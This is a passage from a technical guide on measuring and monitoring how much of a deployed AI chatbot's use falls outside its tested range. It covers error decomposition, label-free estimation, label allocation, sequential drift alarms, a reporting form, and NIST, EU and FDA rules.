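| A GPS check catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The 30% comes from a test in which the monitor caught 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%. With so few misses, the developers can claim only 30% at the confidence they want. The last row cancels the benefit of both checks. Kläs and colleagues count every labelling mistake as a failure because a mislabelled test image might hide a miss.

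The chatbot's operator could lower its bound by passing flagged requests to nurses. The detector in the running example flags 80% of out-of-range requests, so about 0.98% of all requests would be out of range and still reach the model. If the nurses answer correctly, the bound falls from 7.7% to 3.8% per request, and from 11.9% to 4.6% with people weighted equally. But the nurses would have to answer 86,600 requests each week, 55% of which the chatbot's tests had covered.

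Kläs and colleagues wouldn't accept the 80% in a safety argument made before launch. Developers have test data from inside the scope but no representative sample from outside it, so they can measure an advanced detector's false alarms but not how many out-of-scope inputs it catches. Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but leave them out of the calculation. They include the GPS check because developers can estimate its effect from earlier data.

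An operator who hand-labels a random sample of real requests does have evidence for the 80% figure, because the sample contains out-of-range requests in their natural proportions. That evidence covers only the kinds of request that have already arrived.

### Split a drop in performance into its causes

If the 3% in-range error rate comes from the tests, it may be wrong for in-range requests in real use. Hard questions may have become more common, or the right answers may have changed. Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), separates such effects. It requires labelled examples from real use, but fewer than training a new model would.

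The method works as follows when the original dataset and the one from real use are the same size:

1. Train a domain classifier on the two datasets to get c(x), the probability that an input x came from real use.
2. Weight each original example by c(x) and each example from real use by 1 − c(x). An input that appears in only one of the datasets gets a weight near zero. Both weighted datasets now have approximately the same mix of inputs, called the shared distribution.
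3. Compute the average error on the original data, the weighted original data, the weighted data from real use and the unweighted data from real use.
4. Subtract each of these four averages from the next to get the three terms.

If p(x) is how often an input occurs in the original data and q(x) is how often it occurs in real use, the shared distribution is proportional to p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Cai and colleagues tried other definitions and found that the conclusions barely changed.

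In a hypothetical example, developers tested an AI X-ray reader on adults' chests and hands, and a hospital then also used it on children.

| | Share of tests | Shared distribution | Share of real use | Error in tests | Error in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult chest | 60% | 45.5% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Adult hand | 40% | 54.5% | 60% | 6% | 8% |
| Child | 0% | 0% | 10% | untested | 15% |

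The four averages are 3.0%, 3.7%, 4.8% and 6.6%, so the error rate rises by 3.6 percentage points in three steps:

- **0.7 points** come from the move to the shared distribution, because hands are harder than chests and became more common. When this term is large, the developers can often retrain the model on their existing data with more weight on the hard cases.
- **1.1 points** come from a changed link between images and right answers, because the same kind of hand X-ray now produces more errors. Developers then need newly labelled data, or a missing piece of information that explains the change.
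- **1.8 points** come from the move from the shared distribution to real use, which contains kinds of image that were rare or absent before. The usual remedy is to collect more of them.

The out-of-range images, which are the children's X-rays, account for only 0.9 of the 1.8 points in the last figure. Without them, the error rate in real use would be 5.7%. The rest of the difference comes from hands, which are even more common in real use than in the shared distribution. To measure the effect of out-of-range inputs, an analyst should compare error rates inside and outside the written boundary, and use DISDE to find out why in-range errors differ from those in the tests.

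When Cai and colleagues moved their employment model from West Virginia to Maryland, its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, with standard errors of about 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7. Only the middle term, for a changed relationship between demographics and employment, is clearly more than chance. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects whether they have a job. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia's data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They already knew which variable was missing, but an analyst who sees the same three numbers learns only that the relationship changed and has to use knowledge of the subject to work out why.

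In a second experiment, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The last term was 17.2 points and the others were close to zero, as one would expect when most users are unlike anyone in the training data. Collecting data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. They then repeated the experiment with training data that included all ages but too many young people. The last term was still the largest, at 5.2 points, but reweighting the existing data alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. A large last term therefore doesn't prove that new data are necessary.

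Reducing the measured shift doesn't always reduce errors. Cai and colleagues tested a method that trains a network to represent old and new satellite images so similarly that a classifier can't easily tell them apart. With ordinary training, the two terms for changed inputs totaled 7.4 points and the term for a changed relationship was zero. The method cut the changed-input total to 1.7 points but raised the changed-relationship term to 5.3, and the model did no better on the new images. An operator who watched only a score for unfamiliar inputs would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

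DISDE explains changes in average error only, so it can't decompose a score for the worst-served group. It also requires the two datasets to have some kinds of input in common.

### What a change of users does to a fine-tuned language model

Seegmiller and Preum also measured how a change in prompts affects a model's answers. Their framework, LENS, uses the first prompt and answer from 479,000 English conversations in WildChat. They trained small models on one set of prompts and tried them on another, in 192 combinations of three kinds:

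- **Time.** The model learned from prompts up to one month and then answered prompts from a later one.
- **User group.** It learned from one of eight groups, such as early heavy users, and answered another. The researchers used internet addresses to tell people apart.
- **Geography.** It learned from one of nine places, such as Paris or California, and answered prompts from another.

Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets of 5,000 or 10,000 prompts, which produced 81 models. They compared each one with a second model, which was the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the target group or period. Both answered the same 100 prompts, none of which the second model had trained on, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

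| | MAUVE (higher means more similar) | Losses to the opponent | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Geography | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Two random samples from the whole collection had a MAUVE of 0.96.

The paper's abstract reports large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". That figure is the average of the three loss rates, 44%, 87% and 88%. It doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73% or that 73% of the answers were wrong, because a model can lose a comparison with a correct answer if the other model's answer is slightly more helpful. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. The model trained on older prompts lost 54% of them, so the effect of time is small.

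By MAUVE, prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different months, but the loss rate across user groups was about twice as high. The pair of California and Tokyo had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time, but its loss rate was 77%, compared with 44% for shifts over time. The score was more useful within one kind of shift, since MAUVE fell and the loss rate rose as the gap between training and use grew longer. But an operator can't use it to decide whether a new user group or an old training set is the more urgent problem.

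Part of the difference in loss rates comes from how the comparisons were designed. In the comparisons over time, the opponent trained on all months up to the target month, so its training data overlapped heavily with the other model's. If one model trained on months 0 to 2 and its opponent on months 0 to 5, half of the opponent's data came from the same months. In the other comparisons, the opponent trained only on the target group or place, which gave it a much larger advantage.

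The win rates of 1% and 2% are surprisingly low for two versions of the same model that differ only in a few thousand training prompts. Repetition may explain some of this. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send variations of one template. They removed exact duplicates, but when a model is trained on a group's prompts, the test could still contain near-copies of them. Repeating the experiment with different people in the training and test prompts would help test this.

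These results are most relevant to an organization that fine-tunes a small model for one set of users and then offers it to others, such as a clinic whose chatbot was trained on its own patients' questions. They are much less informative about large general-purpose models, whose developers train them on prompts from many groups. The larger of the two Qwen models lost about as often as the smaller, but doubling a model's size is a weak test of what happens in models many times larger. The study also doesn't provide an e_out for the formula, because it measures preference between two answers and doesn't define a tested range.

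### Estimate errors without labels

Finding the error rate normally means having someone check the answers, which is slow and expensive. Sometimes the correct answer isn't known for months, as when a model predicts who will default on a loan. Two papers from October 2026 estimate performance from unlabelled data.

One approach estimates a model's accuracy on new data from its confidence. If a classifier's average confidence on new images is 85%, a simple estimate of its accuracy is 85%. Neural networks are often overconfident, so analysts first adjust the estimate using labelled data. For example, if a model is right on 90% of the labelled cases, the analyst finds the threshold that 90% of its confidence scores on those cases exceed. If 82% of the scores on new data exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

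Applying the same adjustment to every class works poorly when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust each class separately. They tested this on pictures of everyday objects and skin lesions, with 197 kinds of change such as added noise or images from another hospital. The error in estimated accuracy fell from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points when averaged over four ways of making the adjustment, and to 2.9 with the best of the four.

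Those errors are too large for the chatbot. Its true error rate is 3.6%, so an estimate that is typically off by 3 points could come out at 1% or 6%. The errors also grow when real use is very different from the labelled data. In one test, Li and colleagues kept only images from the two rarest of ten classes, and the estimate was off by 21.7 points even with separate adjustments.

Out-of-range inputs are the hardest case for this method. The adjustment relies on a link between confidence and accuracy that the analyst measured on labelled cases, and nobody has checked that link on untested kinds of input. If an image shows a disease that isn't among a skin-lesion classifier's labels, every answer the classifier can give is wrong, but its confidence will still be above zero.

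A second approach is to change labelled data from an earlier period to resemble current use, then measure the model's errors on it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows that the right way to change the data depends on why the inputs shifted. Its example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. If recorded listening falls because people are listening less, more of them will leave. But it may also fall because a fault in the data system fills in zeros, even though the customers haven't changed.

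Importance weighting gives more weight to past customers who listened little, which suits the first case. Optimal transport pairs each current record with a similar past one and uses its label, which suits the second. The paper measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who left with the share of actual leavers the model found.

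| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault fills in zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well in one case but makes the estimate worse in the other. When both cases occurred together, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate than either method.

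The paper's own method reproduces the known faults in the labelled data and then reweights the result to match the current customers. In the tests with missing customer data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 percentage points when no change was assumed, 4.9 with importance weighting and about 3 with this combined method. However, the researchers introduced the faults and specified which ones the method should reproduce, whereas an operator would first have to find them.

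In a simulated twelve-week run, the combined method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of customers who left had almost doubled since the week before, and the researchers couldn't establish why. One possibility is a pure concept shift, which unlabelled data can't reveal. The run is also further evidence that a big change in the data may do little damage. In week 6, a failed lookup removed profile information from many records, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. A change in how the system recorded payment types mattered more.

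Both papers study models that output a class, a number or an outline in an image. A chatbot writes free text, so its operator would also have to decide what counts as its confidence. Label-free estimates can help an operator decide when to check answers, but they can't replace the checks, especially outside the validated range.

### Spend a limited number of labels

A label here is an expert's judgement of whether an answer is right or wrong. For the chatbot, a clinician has to read each answer to label it, so the operator can collect only a limited number of labels.

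The first hundred labels on out-of-range answers are the most valuable, because they replace the assumption that all of these answers are wrong. Suppose clinicians check 100 random out-of-range answers, each given to a different person, and find 15 errors. The operator can then be 95% confident that the out-of-range error rate is below about 22%. With an in-range error rate of 3%, the bound on the overall error rate per request falls from 7.7% to 3.9%. This bound covers only the kinds of out-of-range request sent in that period, so a new kind would require new labels.

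After that, the best division depends on what the operator wants to know. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, survey statisticians use Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to

group's share of requests × √(e·(1 − e))

where e is the group's error rate. The square root measures how much the results vary within the group. For the chatbot, the products are 0.9512 × 0.171 = 0.162 in range and 0.0488 × 0.357 = 0.017 outside it, so 9.7% of the labels should go to out-of-range requests. The operator has to guess the error rates beforehand, but the first hundred labels from each side are good enough for that.

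With 2,000 labels on independent requests, the 95% margins of error are:

| Out-of-range / in-range labels | Overall error rate | In-range rate | Out-of-range rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 / 1,902 (natural proportions) | 0.81 points | 0.77 points | 7.1 points |
| 194 / 1,806 (Neyman allocation) | 0.79 points | 0.79 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 1.01 points | 1.06 points | 2.2 points |

Neyman allocation barely improves the overall estimate, but it makes the out-of-range rate noticeably more precise with almost no drawback. An even split makes the overall estimate somewhat worse, but the out-of-range rate is more than twice as precise as under Neyman allocation. The even split is better for an operator deciding whether to block out-of-range requests or send them to a nurse, because that decision depends on e_out. If everyone should count once, the operator can draw one random request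 per person. Out-of-range requests then make up 9.2% of the draw instead of 4.88%, and the best share of labels to give them rises from 9.7% to 17.5%.

Only 45% of the detector's flags are correct, so the operator has to read about 430 flagged requests to find 194 that are out of range. Someone without medical training can do much of this reading, since it involves comparing each request with a written definition rather than judging the answer. But flagged requests alone would give a biased error rate if the chatbot does better or worse on the out-of-range requests that the detector misses. The operator should also search a random sample of unflagged requests for out-of-range ones, and weight each group by its real size.

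An operator can also use labels to move requests into the validated range, such as those from the 1,000 users who write only in Tagalog. If clinicians check 59 answers in Tagalog and find no errors, the error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, and the operator can count Tagalog as tested if that rate is acceptable. But if the chatbot were wrong in Tagalog 3% of the time, the same rate as in range, it would pass this test only 17% of the time. The operator should plan a larger test that allows a few errors, and set the number of answers and the number of errors allowed before the clinicians start reading.

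## Repeat the measurement, report it and check someone else's

An out-of-range share describes one version of a system, one group of users and one definition of the validated range. If any of these changes, the old figure may no longer hold. An analyst who repeats the measurement also has to distinguish a change in use from a change in the method.

### When a result expires

Strictly, no cell counts as tested after a model update until the operator reruns the tests. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, send a language model the same prompt many times and record how often it gives each answer. They warn that the results hold only for the model, prompt and settings they tested, and that a similar architecture isn't enough evidence to extend them to another model.

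The sample of real requests can be reused after an update, because each request still belongs to the same cell. Suppose the new version of the patient-information chatbot passes everywhere except in long conversations about medication, which used to be in range and make up 1.5% of requests. The share of requests out of range rises from 4.88% to 6.38%, even though users' behavior hasn't changed.

A new user group leaves the tests valid but makes the sample incomplete. If a hospital network adds 20,000 people and 30% of the average newcomer's requests are out of range, the mean personal share rises from 9.2% to 11.1%. The operator only needs to sample the newcomers if the existing users haven't changed their habits.

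A new feature can affect both the tests and the sample. If the chatbot starts accepting photographs and nobody has tested it on them, every request with a photograph is out of range. If such requests made up 4% of the total and the rest were as before, the request share would be 8.7%.

Use also changes gradually, with no single event to prompt a new measurement. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question in the field, and some of the practitioners they consulted asked whether to monitor after particular events or on a fixed schedule. An operator can do both, measuring after each of the changes above and at regular intervals.

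Sampling error limits how often the measurement is worth repeating. With 2,000 sampled users, the margin of error is about 0.85 percentage points on the request share and about 1.2 points on the difference between two such samples. Weekly measurements of this size would mostly record noise. A full measurement every three months, with the detector running on all traffic in between, would make better use of the same labels.

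### Keep the series comparable

Changing the definition can change the share even if the system and its users stay the same. The remedy is to keep an old sample and rescore it under the new definition.

Suppose the operator raises the support threshold for medication questions from 59 test cases per cell to 299. It has an archive of 10,000 requests, drawn independently in March, and draws another 10,000 in September. These figures are invented.

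| | March sample | September sample |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 4.88% | 5.60% |
| New definition | 6.50% | 7.50% |

Comparing March's published 4.88% with September's 7.50% gives a rise of 2.6 points. Most of that comes from the higher threshold, which raises the March figure by 1.6 points when applied to the same sample. Use outside the tested range rose by 0.7 points under the old threshold and 1.0 under the new one, both only slightly more than chance could explain.

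Scoring the same requests twice measures the effect of the new threshold precisely, because there are no chance differences between samples. The margin of error on the 1.6-point effect is 0.25 points. It would have been 0.64 points if the operator had applied each definition to a separate sample.

Calculating the share under both definitions for a few periods shows whether the ratio of the new share to the old is stable. Here the ratio is 1.33 in March and 1.34 in September, so the operator could reasonably rescale older figures whose samples no longer exist. If the ratio had moved from 1.3 to 2, the series would need a visible break.

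An archive also helps when the people or software doing the labelling change. For example, if Meta's retrained reviewers relabelled an old sample, the company could see how much of the apparent rise in nudity on Instagram comes from the new training.

Privacy rules may stop an operator from keeping conversations, but each request's recorded features, such as its language, topic and length, are enough to apply a new threshold or merge cells. If the new definition uses a feature that nobody recorded, the operator has to run both definitions on new requests before retiring the old one.

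### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. With weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, if nothing changes and the results are independent.

One solution is to test at the 0.1% level each week, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm in a year to about 5%. But the operator has to choose the number of tests in advance. Continuing into a second year, or checking daily after a worrying news story, raises the total chance of a false alarm above 5%.

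Sequential methods instead give one guarantee for the whole run. They compute a confidence bound after each new batch of data and make it wide enough that the chance of it ever being wrong stays below a chosen limit. An operator can then check as often as they like and stop at the first alarm. The bound is wider than a single test on the same data would give, so the alarm comes later.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

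Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a sequential bound with prediction-powered inference, which uses many machine labels and corrects them with a few true ones. Their method, PPRM, raises an alarm when a deployed model's average error has risen by more than a tolerated amount:

1. Estimate the model's error rate under normal conditions, and take an upper bound on it.
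2. At each later step, collect a few inputs with true labels and a larger number without. A second model guesses the label of every input.
3. Estimate the error rate at that step as η × (error on the unlabelled inputs, by the guessed labels) + (true error on the labelled inputs − η × error on the same inputs, by the guessed labels).
4. Average the estimates from all steps so far, and take a lower bound on that average.
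5. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 by more than the tolerance.

The weight η serves the same purpose as λ in PPI++. The estimate is again right on average, even if the second model is poor. PPRM sets η from earlier data only, because choosing it after seeing the current batch could bias the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator chooses. The proof holds for any kind of shift and any quality of guessed label. It requires some true labels and assumes the inputs in each batch are independent draws from the same source. For a chatbot, labelling several requests from one person would break the independence assumption, so each batch should contain random requests from different people.

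In the experiments, each step supplied 1 labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. One test added more and more noise to the images shown to a classifier, and the classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised the alarm at about step 760, and a version that used only the true labels raised it at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm in the period studied.

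Another test gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onwards. The model's average error passed the limit at step 280. PPRM detected this at about step 500, and the method that used only true labels detected it at about step 530. PPRM therefore shortened the delay modestly, from about 250 steps to about 220.

Better guesses led to earlier alarms. The average alarm came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but at step 528 with the weakest model and η fixed at 1, about the same as with no guesses. Guessed labels can even delay an alarm, because adding and subtracting them widens the range of values an estimate can take, and the bound has to allow for that. Zhang and colleagues show that the guesses must reduce the variance enough to make up for the wider range.

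Most of these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far higher than the usual 5%. In a separate check with no harmful shift and a 15% limit, the observed false-alarm rate stayed below the limit throughout.

PPRM tracks average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a sudden failure after a long good record. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and the chatbot's error rate jumps by 6 points after 40 normal weeks. The average would take another 20 weeks to rise by 2 points, and allowing for chance would lengthen the delay. If the jump came after only 4 normal weeks, the average would rise that much in 2 weeks. Restarting the average with each model update limits the delay, but every restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

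The method monitors errors, but the same calculation works for the out-of-range share. A request scores 1 if a person labels it out of range and 0 if not, and the detector's flags serve as the guessed labels. An approximation in the paper's appendix gives the number of hand labels needed to detect a doubling of the chatbot's out-of-range share of requests, from 4.88% to 9.76%, as about 770 without the flags and about 640 with them. This assumes a tolerance of 2 percentage points, a 5% limit on false alarms, an exactly known baseline and a share that doubled before monitoring began. At 100 labels a week, the alarm would come after six to eight weeks.

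### A form for reporting the result

A reader needs to know what the percentage counts, how the analyst obtained it and which people it leaves out. The form below reports one week of the patient-information chatbot's use, with invented entries. The intervals assume the within-user correlation of 0.3 from the sampling example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, instructions and tools in use on 1 March |
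| Validated range | 480 cells: 4 languages, 10 topics, 3 lengths, short or long conversations, tools on or off. A cell counts as tested if it has at least 59 test cases and they show an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Everything else is out of range. |
| Date of the definition | 1 March, before sampling |
| Period | 2 to 8 March |
| Use covered | 1,000,000 requests from 200,000 users |
| Sample | 2,000 random users and all their requests, about 10,000, labelled by hand |
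| Request share | 4.88% (95% interval 4.0% to 5.7%) |
| Mean personal share | 9.2% (8.2% to 10.2%) |
| Ever-affected share, one week | 15.9% (14.3% to 17.5%) |
| People affected at least once | 31,900 (28,700 to 35,100) |
| Worst-served group | About 1,000 people who write only in Tagalog. All 10 in the sample were affected, so at least 74% of the group is. |
| Detector | Flags 80% of out-of-range requests and 5% of in-range ones. Used only for tracking between reports. |
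| Population adjustment | None, because the sample is a random draw from the users covered |
| Groups not covered | About 10,500 users under 18, whose conversations the operator doesn't keep |
| Valid until | The next change of model, tools or user groups, or 8 June at the latest |

The report should include the under-18s even though nobody can label their requests. With them included, the number of people affected is between 31,900 and 42,400, before accounting for sampling error.

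If the figures had come from a reweighted pilot, the operator would also report the weights, the source of the real group sizes and the effective sample size.

Journalists will probably quote one sentence, so it helps to supply one, such as "In the week of 2 to 8 March, about 31,900 of 200,000 users sent at least one request of a kind we have not shown the chatbot can handle." This gives the period and the denominator without implying that 31,900 people received wrong answers. A note about planned changes to the method is also useful, like OpenAI's warning that its estimates may change.

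### Signs of a bad report

The same week of use can produce very different headlines:

| Reported figure | What went wrong | Figure in the form |
|---|---|---|
| "5% of use" | No unit, so readers may take it for a share of people | 4.88% of requests, 15.9% of people |
| 28% of users affected | The analyst counted everyone with a raw flag | 15.9% |
| 3.7% of requests | The analyst merged long and short conversations after seeing the data | 4.88% |
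| 1.3% of requests | The analyst left out requests in untested languages | 4.88% |

The 28% is about 56,000 people, many of whom were flagged only by mistake. A report that counts users but gives no false-positive rate deserves particular suspicion, especially if some users send many requests.

The 3.7% and 1.3% figures assume, as before, that three-quarters of the chatbot's out-of-range requests are in untested languages and the rest are in conversations that are too long. Merging long conversations with short ones removes that remaining quarter from the out-of-range count. A reader can check for this by seeing whether the definition predates the sample and stays the same throughout.

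Leaving out untested languages distorts the measurement even more, because it removes exactly the requests that the measurement is meant to count. An operator may call the remaining requests "supported use", which sounds harmless. A reader can spot the omission by comparing the denominator, 963,400, with the operator's published total of 1,000,000.

Some errors show up in simple arithmetic, without access to the data:

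- The ever-affected share can't be smaller than the mean personal share for the same people and period.
- The number of affected people can't exceed the number of out-of-range requests. In the form, 48,800 requests came from 31,900 people, or about 1.5 each.
- The raw flagged share should not be clearly below the detector's false-positive rate.
- An interval of 4.5% to 5.3% from 10,000 requests is too narrow if the requests came from only 2,000 people.

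A report can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, because an operator could define the cells so broadly that almost everything counts as tested. The definition therefore has to be public.

### NIST AI 800-4

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its survey of the problems in this field, NIST AI 800-4, in March 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. The appendix that lists these attendance figures also gives a total of over 250, but they add up to 216.

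Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into themes. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The document also does not measure how common each problem is. It is good evidence that practitioners face these problems, but weak evidence about which ones matter most.

Participants repeatedly said that standards were missing. One complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and others said that it was often unclear what to measure. Participants also wanted agreed baselines, with thresholds for how far a system may depart from them before someone reviews it. US financial supervisors haven't filled this gap for language models. Their 2026 guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI, according to Garcia-Lorite and Merino.

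Rao and colleagues classify detecting drift as a barrier (a known obstacle) rather than a neglected topic. Comparing data from before and after deployment is part of the difficulty, and correct answers for real inputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, but the document gives no method.

The document comes closer to counting people when it discusses who uses a system. Operators often don't know whether their users are children, older people or doctors, and one participant noted that this changes the stakes. The document also raises the problem that harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any individual case. However, it sets no requirements, including for reporting the share of use outside the tested range or a count of people.

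### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still complies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, keeps the requirement to base this work on a written monitoring plan. The original Act called for binding rules on what the plan must contain. The amendment instead requires the European Commission to adopt guidance and a template by 2 September 2027.

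The amendment also postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. A major model update to one of those systems could therefore invalidate the old measurement and bring in the legal duties at the same time.

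It is less clear when the monitoring duty begins. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the article on monitoring is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* accordingly reports that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in many Annex I products. But the postponed part includes the article that determines which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duty may have no systems to cover until that article applies.

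The Act does use numbers of users, but for other purposes. Annex XIII, which the amendment doesn't change, lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One is the number of registered end-users. Another is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Under the amendment, the Commission's AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, which EU law defines by monthly users.

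These criteria count everyone who uses a model or platform, however well the developer has tested it for them. The Act doesn't require providers to report an out-of-range share or the number of people affected by out-of-range inputs. The Commission could still include both in its template.

### The FDA and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for advice on the problem but hasn't set a rule. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observes that tests of many AI-enabled medical devices rely mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions such as patient demographics, clinical practice and data inputs change. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) dates the request to 30 September 2025, and comments closed on 1 December.

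The questions cover much of the same information as the reporting form: which metrics developers use, over what period, from what data, and what triggers a closer look. None covers the share of inputs outside the tested range or the number of patients affected. The FDA also states that the document is neither draft nor final guidance.

Its draft guidance of January 2025 on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime goes further by covering monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, plans to issue a final version. She also said that developers must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in that population. Those steps address the match between the test population and the users, but they don't include measuring any remaining gap.

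The FDA lets a manufacturer describe planned model updates in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make those changes to an approved device without a further application, as long as the device stays safe and effective. The plan must include performance requirements, and in August 2025 the agency published nonbinding recommendations on what else to put in it. A manufacturer could use the plan to commit to remeasuring the out-of-range share after every update.
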